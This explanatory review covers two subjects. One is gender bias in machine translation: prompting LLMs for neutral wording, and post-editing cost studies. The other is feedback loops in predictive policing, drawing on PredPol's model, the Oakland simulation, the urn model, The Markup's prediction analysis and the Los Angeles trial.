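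Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, adapted the idea to large language models. They inferred each person's gender from the context and included it in the prompt, either as a tag or in an ordinary sentence.

The user can also supply missing information. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) describes a web tool that looks for ambiguities in the original text, asks the user what was meant, and rewrites the translation accordingly. Fairslator works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and Měchura is rebuilding it as open-source software at the University of Vienna. Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have also introduced ways to rewrite translations in another gender or form of address. Of these methods, only asking the user can supply a fact missing from the text, but it requires a user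 who is present and knows the answer.

Tags can in principle cover more than two genders. Saunders and colleagues added a neutral tag with invented placeholder endings, since Spanish and German have no agreed neutral endings. The best version used the placeholder for 56.5% of the people in Spanish and 27.3% in German. This showed that a system can learn a new ending from a few hundred examples, though not yet reliably.

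### Asking a language model for neutral or paired translations

A user can ask a large language model for different wording, but the results can be wrong. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early test in which ChatGPT was asked to translate 50 English sentences into Italian and give every possible gender alternative. It handled 16 sentences completely correctly. It left out valid alternatives for half of the sentences, and all the missing ones contained feminine forms. It gave wrong alternatives for 17 sentences. For a sentence about a mother, it offered versions about a father, a brother and a sister. For a sentence about a psychiatrist, it gave correct masculine and feminine versions, then added two that changed the profession to gynaecologist.

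An ordinary request for one translation would probably not have produced these errors. The model apparently varied gender in response to the prompt without tracking which genders the English had already specified. The results date from early 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, ran a much larger test of a different request. They asked five openly available models to use neutral wording when the English leaves gender open and gendered wording when it does not. In Italian, for example, "pensioners" should become "le persone pensionate" ("retired people") instead of the masculine "i pensionati". The test used 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), and half of the sentences were ambiguous. The models had to label each sentence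 "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it. Every prompt included the rule and four worked examples, and some added detailed guidelines.

The models were good at labelling but worse at translating. After writing "gendered", they nearly always used gendered forms, but after writing "neutral", their rate of neutral translations was often below 50%. Italian and Greek had the fewest correct neutral translations. Guidelines helped, especially in larger models. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did no better than the small models.

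Savoldi and colleagues then examined the best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to see which parts of the prompt influenced its output. The label "neutral" influenced gendered translations about as much as neutral ones, so the model could produce the correct label and still produce a gendered translation. Choosing the label may also have required less understanding than it seems, since the model appeared to look for words like "he" and "her" and to answer "neutral" when it found none.

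Neutral translation is also harder than choosing between a masculine and a feminine ending, because there is no single right answer. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three used identical wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. This variation also makes the translations hard to score. Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score them, and its scores matched those of human annotators on 92% of a sample.

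Prompting has a more basic limitation. It only helps people who know that the problem exists and think to mention it.

### Who pays for the corrections

Until such fixes work reliably, someone has to correct the output. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured gender bias as the extra effort this correction takes when the text refers to a woman rather than a man.

Eighty-eight people edited translations from Google Translate, with instructions to fix essential errors and to make the people in each sentence either all feminine or all masculine. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Each sample had 250 sentences, which the participants edited into both genders. Everyone produced some feminine and some masculine versions, but nobody edited the same translation twice, since the second attempt would have been quicker. Software recorded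 how long the editing took, and the researchers counted how many words had to change.

| Language and editors | English gives the gender? | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, professionals | Yes | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, professionals | No (talks) | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
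| Italian, professionals | No (biographies) | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| Spanish, professionals | No (biographies) | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, professionals | No (biographies) | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, students | No (biographies) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |

On average, feminine versions took a little over twice as long to edit as masculine ones and needed about three times as many edits. (The paper's summary gives the ratio as four, but its averages are 12.74 and 3.98.) Most masculine versions needed no editing. The students were faster than the professionals because they changed little except gendered words, so their figures come closest to isolating the extra work of correcting gender. In the students' work, feminine versions needed seven times as many edits.

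Savoldi and colleagues also used the Italian results from professionals to calculate what this would cost for a text of 5,629 words. Some agencies pay translators according to how much they had to change. Under one such price list, the masculine version would cost €177.30 and the feminine one €202.63, so the customer would pay 14% more for the feminine version. Other agencies pay a fixed rate per word. Both versions would then cost €177.30, but the translator would spend an average of 2 hours 43 minutes editing the feminine version, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the masculine one.

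The extra time is a more reliable finding than the 14% extra cost to the customer, which depends on a narrow margin. Under the price list, the translator is paid more once there are 10 edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.92. With slightly fewer edits, the customer would have paid nothing extra and the translator would have borne the whole cost, even under the first scheme.

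Sometimes nobody edits the translation. A woman who has her CV translated into a language she can't read won't notice if it describes her as a man, and the employer may think that she or her translator was careless. Editing time doesn't capture this harm, and the experiment could not measure it because every editor was told which gender to produce.

The sentences were also unusual because every one needed a gendered translation. The gap would be smaller in a manual or a weather report, though biographies and job applications are probably much like the test sentences. The experiment tested only Google Translate, and the figures are now two years old.

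### Why a better score may not save much work

Savoldi and colleagues compared their measurements with an automatic bias score, the difference between the same output's BLEU scores against a feminine and a masculine human translation. Across sentences, the size of this difference correlated only weakly with the differences in edits (−0.19) and time (−0.18), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in either. This may be partly because BLEU is erratic on single sentences. Savoldi and colleagues did not test WinoMT accuracy, and neither of the fine-tuning studies timed any editors, so nobody knows how much work a 20-point gain on WinoMT would save.

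The practical benefit would probably be smaller than the score suggests. Nearly all of the 388 sentences give the person's gender, as do WinoMT's. Saunders and Byrne deliberately left out sentences that don't, such as "The doctor had been busy". Yet in the TED talks that Rescigno and colleagues annotated, both of the systems they tested translated people of unstated gender as masculine far more often than feminine. In the editing experiment, professionals working in Italian made 58% more edits for feminine versions than for masculine ones when the English gave the gender, but 155% and 202% more in the two samples where it did not. A system that used every pronoun correctly would remove the extra editing only where the English gives the gender, which is the smaller share of the problem.

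## Simulated drug patrols in Oakland and the feedback loop

An editor who knows a person's gender can correct a translation that gets it wrong, but nobody can check a crime forecast this way because no city has a complete record of the crimes committed in it. Two groups of researchers therefore simulated PredPol, one of the best-known crime-prediction tools. In this section, bias means that the records or forecasts give a district a larger share of the crime than it really has.

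### PredPol's formula

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published the method behind the software. Two of them had co-founded the company. They borrowed the method from seismology, where one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries behave somewhat similarly, since a burglar may return to the same street. The software divides a police area into squares 150 metres on a side and calculates an expected rate of crime for each one:

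λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square at time t.
- μ is the background rate, which stays constant and is high in squares with many past crimes.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the square, and Σ adds up the effects of all of them.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers.
- ω determines how quickly the effect of a crime fades.

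Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary immediately adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, raising it to 0.07. This increase falls to about 0.01 after a week and 0.001 after a month. Added up over time, it comes to 0.2 crimes, which is θ.

The program estimates μ, θ and ω from the records. It starts with a guess at the three numbers and uses it to divide the credit for each crime between the background and earlier crimes in the same square. In the example, the rate straight after the first burglary is 0.07, so the program would credit 0.05 ÷ 0.07, or 71%, of a second burglary at that moment to the background and 29% to the first burglary. It then recalculates the three numbers from these shares and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

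In the version Mohler and colleagues tested, the program did this every day at 4 a.m., using the previous 365 days of records. It ranked the squares by λ and mapped the top 20, which officers visited when they had time.

The formula has no term for patrols. If extra officers double the number of drug offences police discover in a square, the program treats this as if drug crime there had doubled.

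### Oakland's drug records

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the formula to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They chose drug crimes because a public health survey gave them an estimate of drug use independent of police records. They later explained in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that such an estimate is harder to find for property or violent crime.

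To estimate drug use in each part of the city, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents with the same mix of ages, sexes, races, incomes and home locations as the real residents in the 2010 census. According to Whitcher's *Quantifying Injustice*, the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health gave the probability that a person with a particular profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, and Lum and Isaac used these probabilities to decide at random which imaginary residents were drug users.

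By this estimate, drug use was about equally common throughout Oakland. Some areas had more users mainly because more people lived there. But in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were largely poor and not white, police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests as in areas outside these two clusters.

The researchers then had the program forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. Each forecast used the previous six months of records, according to Isaac and Lum's 2016 slides. The program mostly flagged the areas that police records already over-represented. Black residents would have been subject to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups, and slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15%. Patrol rates would have differed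 far less between racial groups than between places, presumably because people of every race live in the flagged areas and many Black residents live elsewhere.

This result involves no feedback, because Lum and Isaac left the records unchanged, in effect assuming that the extra patrols discovered no extra crime. The disparity came from the records. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, they said that any reasonable program trained on those records would have made very similar forecasts.

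A second test added the feedback. The researchers increased the number of drug crimes observed by 20% wherever the program sent patrols on a given day, and included the additional crimes in the data for later forecasts. The ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted squares to the rate in all the others rose above its level in the first test, so the forecasts became more concentrated in the places where the program had already been sending officers.

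The test is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because the 20% increase was an assumption, not a measurement of what Oakland's officers would have found. The simulated feedback is also mild. If the increase applied to each day's real records, a square patrolled every day would have 1.2 times its original number of recorded crimes once all six months of records included the increase, and a simple count would then stop rising.

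### Objections and replies

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told the student news service Oakland North that the company did not use drug arrests and relied instead on reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults (*Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, 2016). He considered these reports more objective because police can arrest someone for drugs and then release them without charge. Lum and Isaac replied that they had used crime reports too, including reports of drug crimes that had not led to an arrest. They argued that for reports to be free of the problem, police would have to know about drug crime equally everywhere but make arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

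Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that victims report burglary far more often than anyone reports drug possession. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. They accept that the Oakland simulation identifies a real risk, but point out that most place-based tools forecast crimes that the public reports. Any feedback would then send police back to places where residents were calling for help.

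The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that four of the 38 agencies whose forecasts from 2018 to 2021 it analysed had used PredPol for drug crime. MacDonald said that the company advised against this but left the decision to its customers. The police chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, did not recall any such advice. The Markup also reported that the data feeds included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public. MacDonald's objection was therefore mostly right about how police used the software, but not about every customer.

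Another objection is that Lum and Isaac compared police records with estimates rather than observed offences. The survey was national, and Oakland may differ from the rest of the country. People may also lie about their drug use. Lum and Isaac answered that people have less reason to lie in a health survey than to the police, and that the US Bureau of Justice Statistics has used the survey as a more representative measure of drug use.

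The comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live. Lum and Isaac cited research showing that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. They also said that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. Roughly a third therefore involved selling or distribution, which a survey of drug users does not measure and which may actually be concentrated on a few streets.

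But this probably can't explain most of a 200-fold difference. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10% of residents live in the heavily policed areas, possession is evenly spread across the city, and every sale takes place in those areas. Of every 100 offences, the heavily policed areas would have 6.5 for possession and 35 for selling, and the rest of the city would have 58.5. The heavily policed areas would then have only about six times as many offences per resident as the rest of the city.

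The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study hypothetical, partly because Oakland did not use PredPol. Isaac and Lum replied in The Appeal that the city had budgeted $158,400 over two years to buy it. The police department dropped the plan after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and raised concerns about its effect on minority neighbourhoods. In January 2021, Oakland's city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Ferguson was still right that nobody has observed PredPol directing officers to drug crime in Oakland. The study is evidence about what the method would do with the city's drug crime records.

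Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, questioned whether prejudice always leads to more policing. An officer prejudiced against a victim may record a burglary as trespassing or discourage the victim from filing a report. The records then understate crime in that neighbourhood, so forecasts are lower and the neighbourhood gets fewer patrols. Prejudice against a suspect instead leads the officer to exaggerate the crime. Brantingham simulated both effects by removing crimes from the data or adding them. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), adding 10% more crimes noticeably changed the program's estimates of the parameters μ, θ and ω, while removing crimes had a noticeable effect only at higher percentages.

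Brantingham's argument is persuasive for burglary, where police mostly meet victims. For drug possession, police mostly meet suspects, so the same argument supports Lum and Isaac's conclusion. The argument also covers only how officers record crimes they already know about, and more officers will find more drug offences even if they are all equally fair.

Neither Lum and Isaac's simulation nor the urn model below accounts for the possibility that patrols prevent crime. Mohler and colleagues expected officers in the flagged squares to deter some burglaries and car thefts, which would reduce recorded crime there and weaken the loop. For drug possession, extra officers seem more likely to increase the number of records.

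### Two districts in an urn

Ensign and colleagues asked whether feedback would mislead the police even if officers had no prejudice and found crime at its true rate. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in the first district and a black ball for each one in the second. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

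The proportion of red balls is therefore both the first district's estimated share of crime and the probability that the officer will go there next. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, so patrols should be split evenly. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first discovery in either district makes the split two to one in its favour. That district now has a two-in-three chance of the next patrol, and so of the next discovery. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the split less, and the split settles at a value determined largely by chance in the early draws. Ensign and colleagues used an existing theorem to show that the final split is random and follows a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split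 is equally likely.

The more balls the urn starts with, the more its final mix depends on old records rather than luck. In the earlier example of two districts with 100 drug offences each, police had found 40 in the first and 10 in the second. An urn that starts with 40 red balls and 10 black ones to match those records will end up 80% red on average, and usually between about 70% and 90%.

The outcome changes if crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. The second district should get 11 ÷ 21, or 52.4%, of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that it will eventually get all of them.

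When the urn is evenly split, the second district receives 52.4% of the new balls. When its share reaches 90%, it receives 0.9 × 0.11 ÷ (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10), or 90.8%, of the new balls. Because the second district has more crime, at every point short of 100% it gets a larger share of the new balls than it has of the old ones, so its share keeps rising toward 100%.

This can take a very long time, however. Leaving chance aside, if the number of red balls grows by a factor of g, the number of black balls grows by a factor of g^1.1. If the urn starts evenly split, the ratio of black to red balls is then g^0.1. For the urn to become 90% black, that ratio must reach 9, so g must be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. No police force will ever record that many crimes. With rates this close, old records and luck would matter far more in practice than the one-point difference. Discarding old records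 speeds this up, because each new discovery then makes up a larger part of the data.

### The urn with Oakland's numbers

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the district with the most recorded drug incidents to the one with the second most, and then to a district chosen at random. They used the number of past incidents to set how many balls of each colour the urn started with, and the estimates of drug use as the true crime rates.

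| District | Past incidents in police records | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second busiest | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The records already exaggerated the difference in drug use between districts. The busiest district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If patrols were proportional to drug use, the busiest district would get 3.69 ÷ (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, of the patrols split between it and the second busiest. It would get 61.0% of the patrols split between it and the random district.

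In these simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The simulation ran 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each time. When only discovered incidents counted, the busiest district ended up with 100% of the patrols in both comparisons. The second-busiest district got none, even though it had 43% of the estimated drug use in the pair.

### When residents report crimes too

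Reported incidents weaken the loop because they come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues gave discovered and reported incidents weights that add up to 1, and assumed that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. In the long run, the quieter district's share of the patrols is then:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

Here λ* is the quieter district's true share of crime. To get κ, add up the two districts' reported incidents, multiply by the weight of reported incidents, and divide by the difference between the districts' discovered incidents times their weight. For Oakland's two busiest districts, with both weights at 0.5:

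- λ* = 2.82 ÷ 6.51 = 0.433
- κ = (0.5 × 6.51) ÷ (0.5 × 0.87) = 7.48
- (1 + κ)/2 = 4.241
- x = 4.241 − √(17.989 − 3.241) = 4.241 − 3.840 = 0.401

The busier district gets 59.9% of the patrols, compared with the correct 56.7%, and the quieter one gets 40.1%. The split stays there because the new data are divided in the same proportions. On an average day, the busier district adds 0.5 × 3.69 for reported incidents and 0.599 × 0.5 × 3.69 for discovered ones, a total of 2.950. The quieter district adds 1.976 by the same calculation, so the busier district's share of the new data is 59.9%.

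The result depends heavily on the weights, as the same formula shows:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Busier district's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

PredPol's founders and their critics disagree partly about which row of the table applies. A tool that forecasts burglary from victims' calls belongs near the top, where the feedback loop has little effect, while one that forecasts drug possession belongs near the bottom. Reported incidents also keep old records from having a permanent effect, because the final split no longer depends on the starting numbers.

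Ensign and colleagues were less reassured. They observed that feedback causes little error only when discovered incidents are given little weight or crime rates are similar across areas, and that forecasts are most useful when those rates differ.

They also tested PredPol itself, using Lum and Isaac's version of the program. They simulated a year 300 times, retraining the program each day on the previous 180 days of data. Its forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct split. Including reported incidents did not solve the problem, so the small errors in the table may understate the actual program's errors.

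### Discarding some of what patrols find

As a fix, Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some discovered incidents before they are entered into the program. The more often police go to a district, the larger the share of its discovered incidents they discard. If 90% of patrols go to the first district, police discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the second.

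Suppose that the officer patrols for 1,000 days, and has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district:

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Crimes kept | 9 | 9 |

The records now show equal crime, which is correct. If the second district's rate were 11%, police would discover 11 crimes there and keep 9.9. The ratio would be 11 to 10, which is also correct.

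The method works for any split of patrols. If the first district gets a share x of the patrols and has a crime rate λ₁, its incidents enter the data at a rate of x × λ₁ × (1 − x). If the second district has a crime rate λ₂, its incidents enter at a rate of (1 − x) × λ₂ × x. Dividing one rate by the other cancels x × (1 − x) and leaves the ratio of the true crime rates.

Police do not discard reported incidents, because the reports do not result from patrols. When the data include both reported incidents and those discovered on patrol, a further correction gives full weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit that day, since the officer could not discover incidents there.

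With these changes, the urn converged to the correct split in every Oakland comparison. PredPol's forecasts also moved to around the correct split, though they remained noisy. The fix changes only the input data, so it can be applied without access to PredPol's code, but it requires records that distinguish reported incidents from discovered ones.

Discarding data is wasteful, and in the example police keep only 18 of the 100 crimes they discovered. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative from survey statistics, which keeps every incident but divides each district's count by its share of patrols. The 90 crimes in the first district become 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, and the 10 in the second become 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. This estimate is also correct on average, but each crime in the second district now counts nine times as much as one in the first, so small chance differences in the number discovered there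 can distort it.

The creator of HunchLab, one of PredPol's competitors, told The Markup that the company evened out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received. This limits how concentrated patrols can become but does not make the crime estimates more accurate.

Even when crime estimates are correct, patrols can be out of proportion to crime. In the urn model, the officer visits districts in proportion to their estimated crime, while PredPol ranked squares and sent officers to those at the top. With two districts and one patrol, ranking would send the officer to the busier district every day, even if it were correctly estimated to have only 56.7% of the crime. The fix would then fail too, because no patrol would ever discover anything in the other district.

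A 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues suggests that ranking can create hot spots where none exist. As Semsar and colleagues describe it, crime was spread evenly and at random, and police went to the ten squares that PredPol ranked highest. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Chapman and colleagues blamed the assumptions built into PredPol. Semsar and colleagues doubted this because sending police to only ten squares might produce hot spots whichever program did the ranking.

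The fix also assumes that records follow true crime rates once the number of patrols is taken into account, which is especially doubtful for drug crime. Suppose drug offences are equally common in both districts, but officers stop and search more people in the first, so a patrol there has a 20% chance of discovering an offence, compared with 10% in the second. With 900 days of patrols in the first district and 100 in the second, officers discover 180 and 10 offences. The filter leaves 18 and 9, so the program wrongly estimates that the first district has twice as much drug crime.

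The filter corrects for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime records vary by area and type of crime, that their model assumes they don't, and that their fix might not work without this assumption. Their Oakland test could not reveal this weakness, because the simulated officers discovered drug use at exactly the estimated rate in every district.

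## PredPol's real predictions and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's real forecasts were harder to study than simulated ones because the company did not publish them. In 2021 two news organisations, The Markup and Gizmodo, analysed millions of them they had found online. In this section, bias means that one group gets more predictions or a larger share of arrests than another.

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Its customers ranged from Los Angeles to the small city of Jacksonville, Texas.

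### 5.9 million predictions

A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to cloud storage that PredPol had left without a password. Reporters downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 customers, including some for oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain. The Markup kept only American cities and counties with at least six months of predictions, and discarded predictions for dates when the police weren't using the software. This left more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 places, from February 2018 to January 2021. Each one marked a square 500 feet on a side for officers to patrol during a particular shift.

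The Census Bureau had no recent figures on race and income for areas that small, so the reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, which has about 1,600 residents on average. In each of the 38 places, they took the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest, and compared each set with the place as a whole.

| Residents | Places where their share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Places where their share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
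|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

These counts are minimums, because The Markup used the lowest population estimates that the census margins of error allowed. If predictions were unrelated to race, each count would be about 19. The pattern for white residents is therefore strong, but the 21 places for Latino residents are barely above chance. The Markup also reported that the share of "Black or Latino" residents was above average in the most-targeted areas of 32 places. If that includes every place where either share was higher, 32 is not far above the 28 or so expected by chance.

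Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 places, while those earning more than $200,000 were over-represented in only 8.

The disparities were largest at the extremes. In Salisbury, Maryland, Black residents made up 26% of the population in the median block group but 51% in the most-targeted block groups. One block group in Jacksonville, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in nearly two years, or about 19 a day. PredPol said the department had set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions. Across all block groups, the link between race and predictions was much weaker. In the median city or county, the correlation between a block group's number of predictions and its Black population was 0.16, compared with −0.26 for its white population and 0.27 for its low-income households.

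Block groups are much larger than PredPol's squares, so the averages could hide differences between nearby streets. To check this, the reporters used older census figures for single blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. The main analysis may therefore understate the disparity, though these block groups are only 2% of the total.

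In Farmers Branch, Texas, many of the squares covered shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in wealthier, white neighbourhoods. The Markup counted these squares as predictions about the people living nearby, although the likely offenders and victims were visitors.

### What the forecasts could not show

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, replied that the software had no information about residents' race or income. This is a weak defence, because location is a proxy for both. His better argument was that some areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime.

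The Markup's analysis cannot refute this, because it compared predictions with population rather than with crime. If people in a poor neighbourhood suffer twice as many burglaries as people elsewhere, a forecast that leads to twice as many patrols for them is unequal but may be accurate. A forecast that exaggerates crime there could produce the same disparity.

Forecasts based on victims' reports could still overstate the differences between neighbourhoods, even if officers recorded every call fairly. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022 were reported to the police. An earlier report by the bureau found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to call the police than white and richer ones.

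The study also could not establish whether officers went to the locations the software predicted. The Markup asked every department for records of these visits, and only two supplied any. The inspector general for the Los Angeles police found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations, but more than an hour at some. In West Springfield, Massachusetts, the department never passed the predictions on to its officers.

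Eleven departments provided arrest records. Arrests per resident were higher in the most-targeted areas than in the rest of each city, but arrest rates were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. This suggests that the software picked places where police were already making arrests and had little effect on how many they made. No department could name an arrest that resulted from a prediction. Predictions can't start a feedback loop if officers ignore them, so the 5.9 million predictions are much stronger evidence of a disparity in the advice police received than of what police did.

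### How often the predictions came true

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only city to supply enough patrol records for a test of accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared predictions for the city from 25 February to 18 December 2018 with its crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if police received a report of the right type of crime in the right square during the right shift, which lasted just under 12 hours. The reporters enlarged the squares to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses.

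Plainfield police said they never used the software to direct patrols, and that officers had visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations by coincidence. This made the city a good place to test the forecasts, because an officer who follows a prediction may prevent the crime and make a correct forecast look wrong. The Markup left out the 129 visited locations, which made little difference to the results.

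| Type of crime | Predictions | Predictions that came true | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

The software's success rates could not have been high, because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city that had about one crime a day of the types it predicted. Even if it had correctly predicted all 139 robberies and assaults, with one prediction for each, only 2.4% of its 5,722 predictions would have been correct. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) presented the low rates as evidence that the software had failed.

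The software did better than random guessing would have. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a 600-foot square is roughly 0.2% of the city. A robbery or assault prediction for a randomly chosen square and shift would have come true about 0.05% of the time. The software's predictions came true 0.6% of the time, about 12 times as often. For burglary, guessing would have been right about 0.04% of the time, and the software was right about twice as often. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", which is fair for burglary but not for robbery and assault.

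Beating darts is a low standard, because crime clusters so heavily that anyone who knows the city should be able to do it. One study in Seattle found that half of all reported crime occurred on 4.5% of the blocks. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers believed their own predictions were similar to the software's. A department gains little from an accurate forecast if it would have sent its officers to the same streets anyway.

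The low success rate also matters to people in the predicted squares. More than 99% of the time, an officer looking for the predicted robbery or assault would have gone to a place where nobody reported one. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that such predictions are harmful as well as wasteful, because sending police somewhere can have bad consequences.

Plainfield is one fairly small city, and these results are based on 28 correctly predicted crimes. When officers in Elgin questioned the forecasts, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

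### The Los Angeles trial

To find out whether PredPol changes whom police arrest, researchers need to compare it with what police would have done without it. Brantingham and colleagues did this with data from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013.

Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a human crime analyst independently mapped where they expected burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Both maps had 20 marked squares, all the same size. The officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Over 510 days, the random choice should have made the two sets of days similar in every other respect, including which officers were on duty and how much crime there was.

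The table gives each group's share of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people in the division.

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White | Number of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% | 1,016 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% | 1,614 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% | 1,531 |
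| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2,840 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% | 2,702 |

(North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so Brantingham and colleagues scaled up its algorithm figures to match.)

The shares are almost identical, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.70). But this comparison was very unlikely to detect one, because the squares covered only 0.4% to 1.3% of each division, and only 3% of the table's arrests on analyst days and 6% of those on algorithm days happened inside them.

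The arrests inside the squares are more informative. There were 169 in the analysts' squares and 326 in the algorithm's. The corresponding counts were 82 and 182 for Black people, 67 and 112 for Latino people, and 20 and 32 for white people. The racial shares again did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but the numbers are small. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' squares and 76% in the algorithm's. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower with the algorithm to 17 points higher.

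Brantingham and colleagues attribute the additional arrests to the algorithm's more accurate predictions, since its squares also contained about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per 100 reported crimes were about the same for both maps in Southwest (10.3 and 10.7) and North Hollywood (7.0 and 5.6), and lower for the algorithm in Foothill (14.9 and 8.5). This explanation is reasonable, but people in the algorithm's squares still saw about twice as many arrests around them.

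Both maps could be biased even if the test found no difference between them. Suppose two groups of equal size commit the same number of offences, but police arrest twice as many people from the first group. If they do this whichever map they use, the first group will make up two-thirds of the arrests on both sets of days, and the test will show no difference. The analysts in Los Angeles relied mainly on maps of recent crime, so any distortion in the police records would have affected both methods. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their study whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also warn that the results might be worse if a department used the software for crimes where police have more discretion.

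The trial also did not measure stops and searches. The Los Angeles police had about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and only 1.6% of them were arrests. The researchers thought it unlikely that the algorithm had led to more stops without more arrests, but they had no data to test this.

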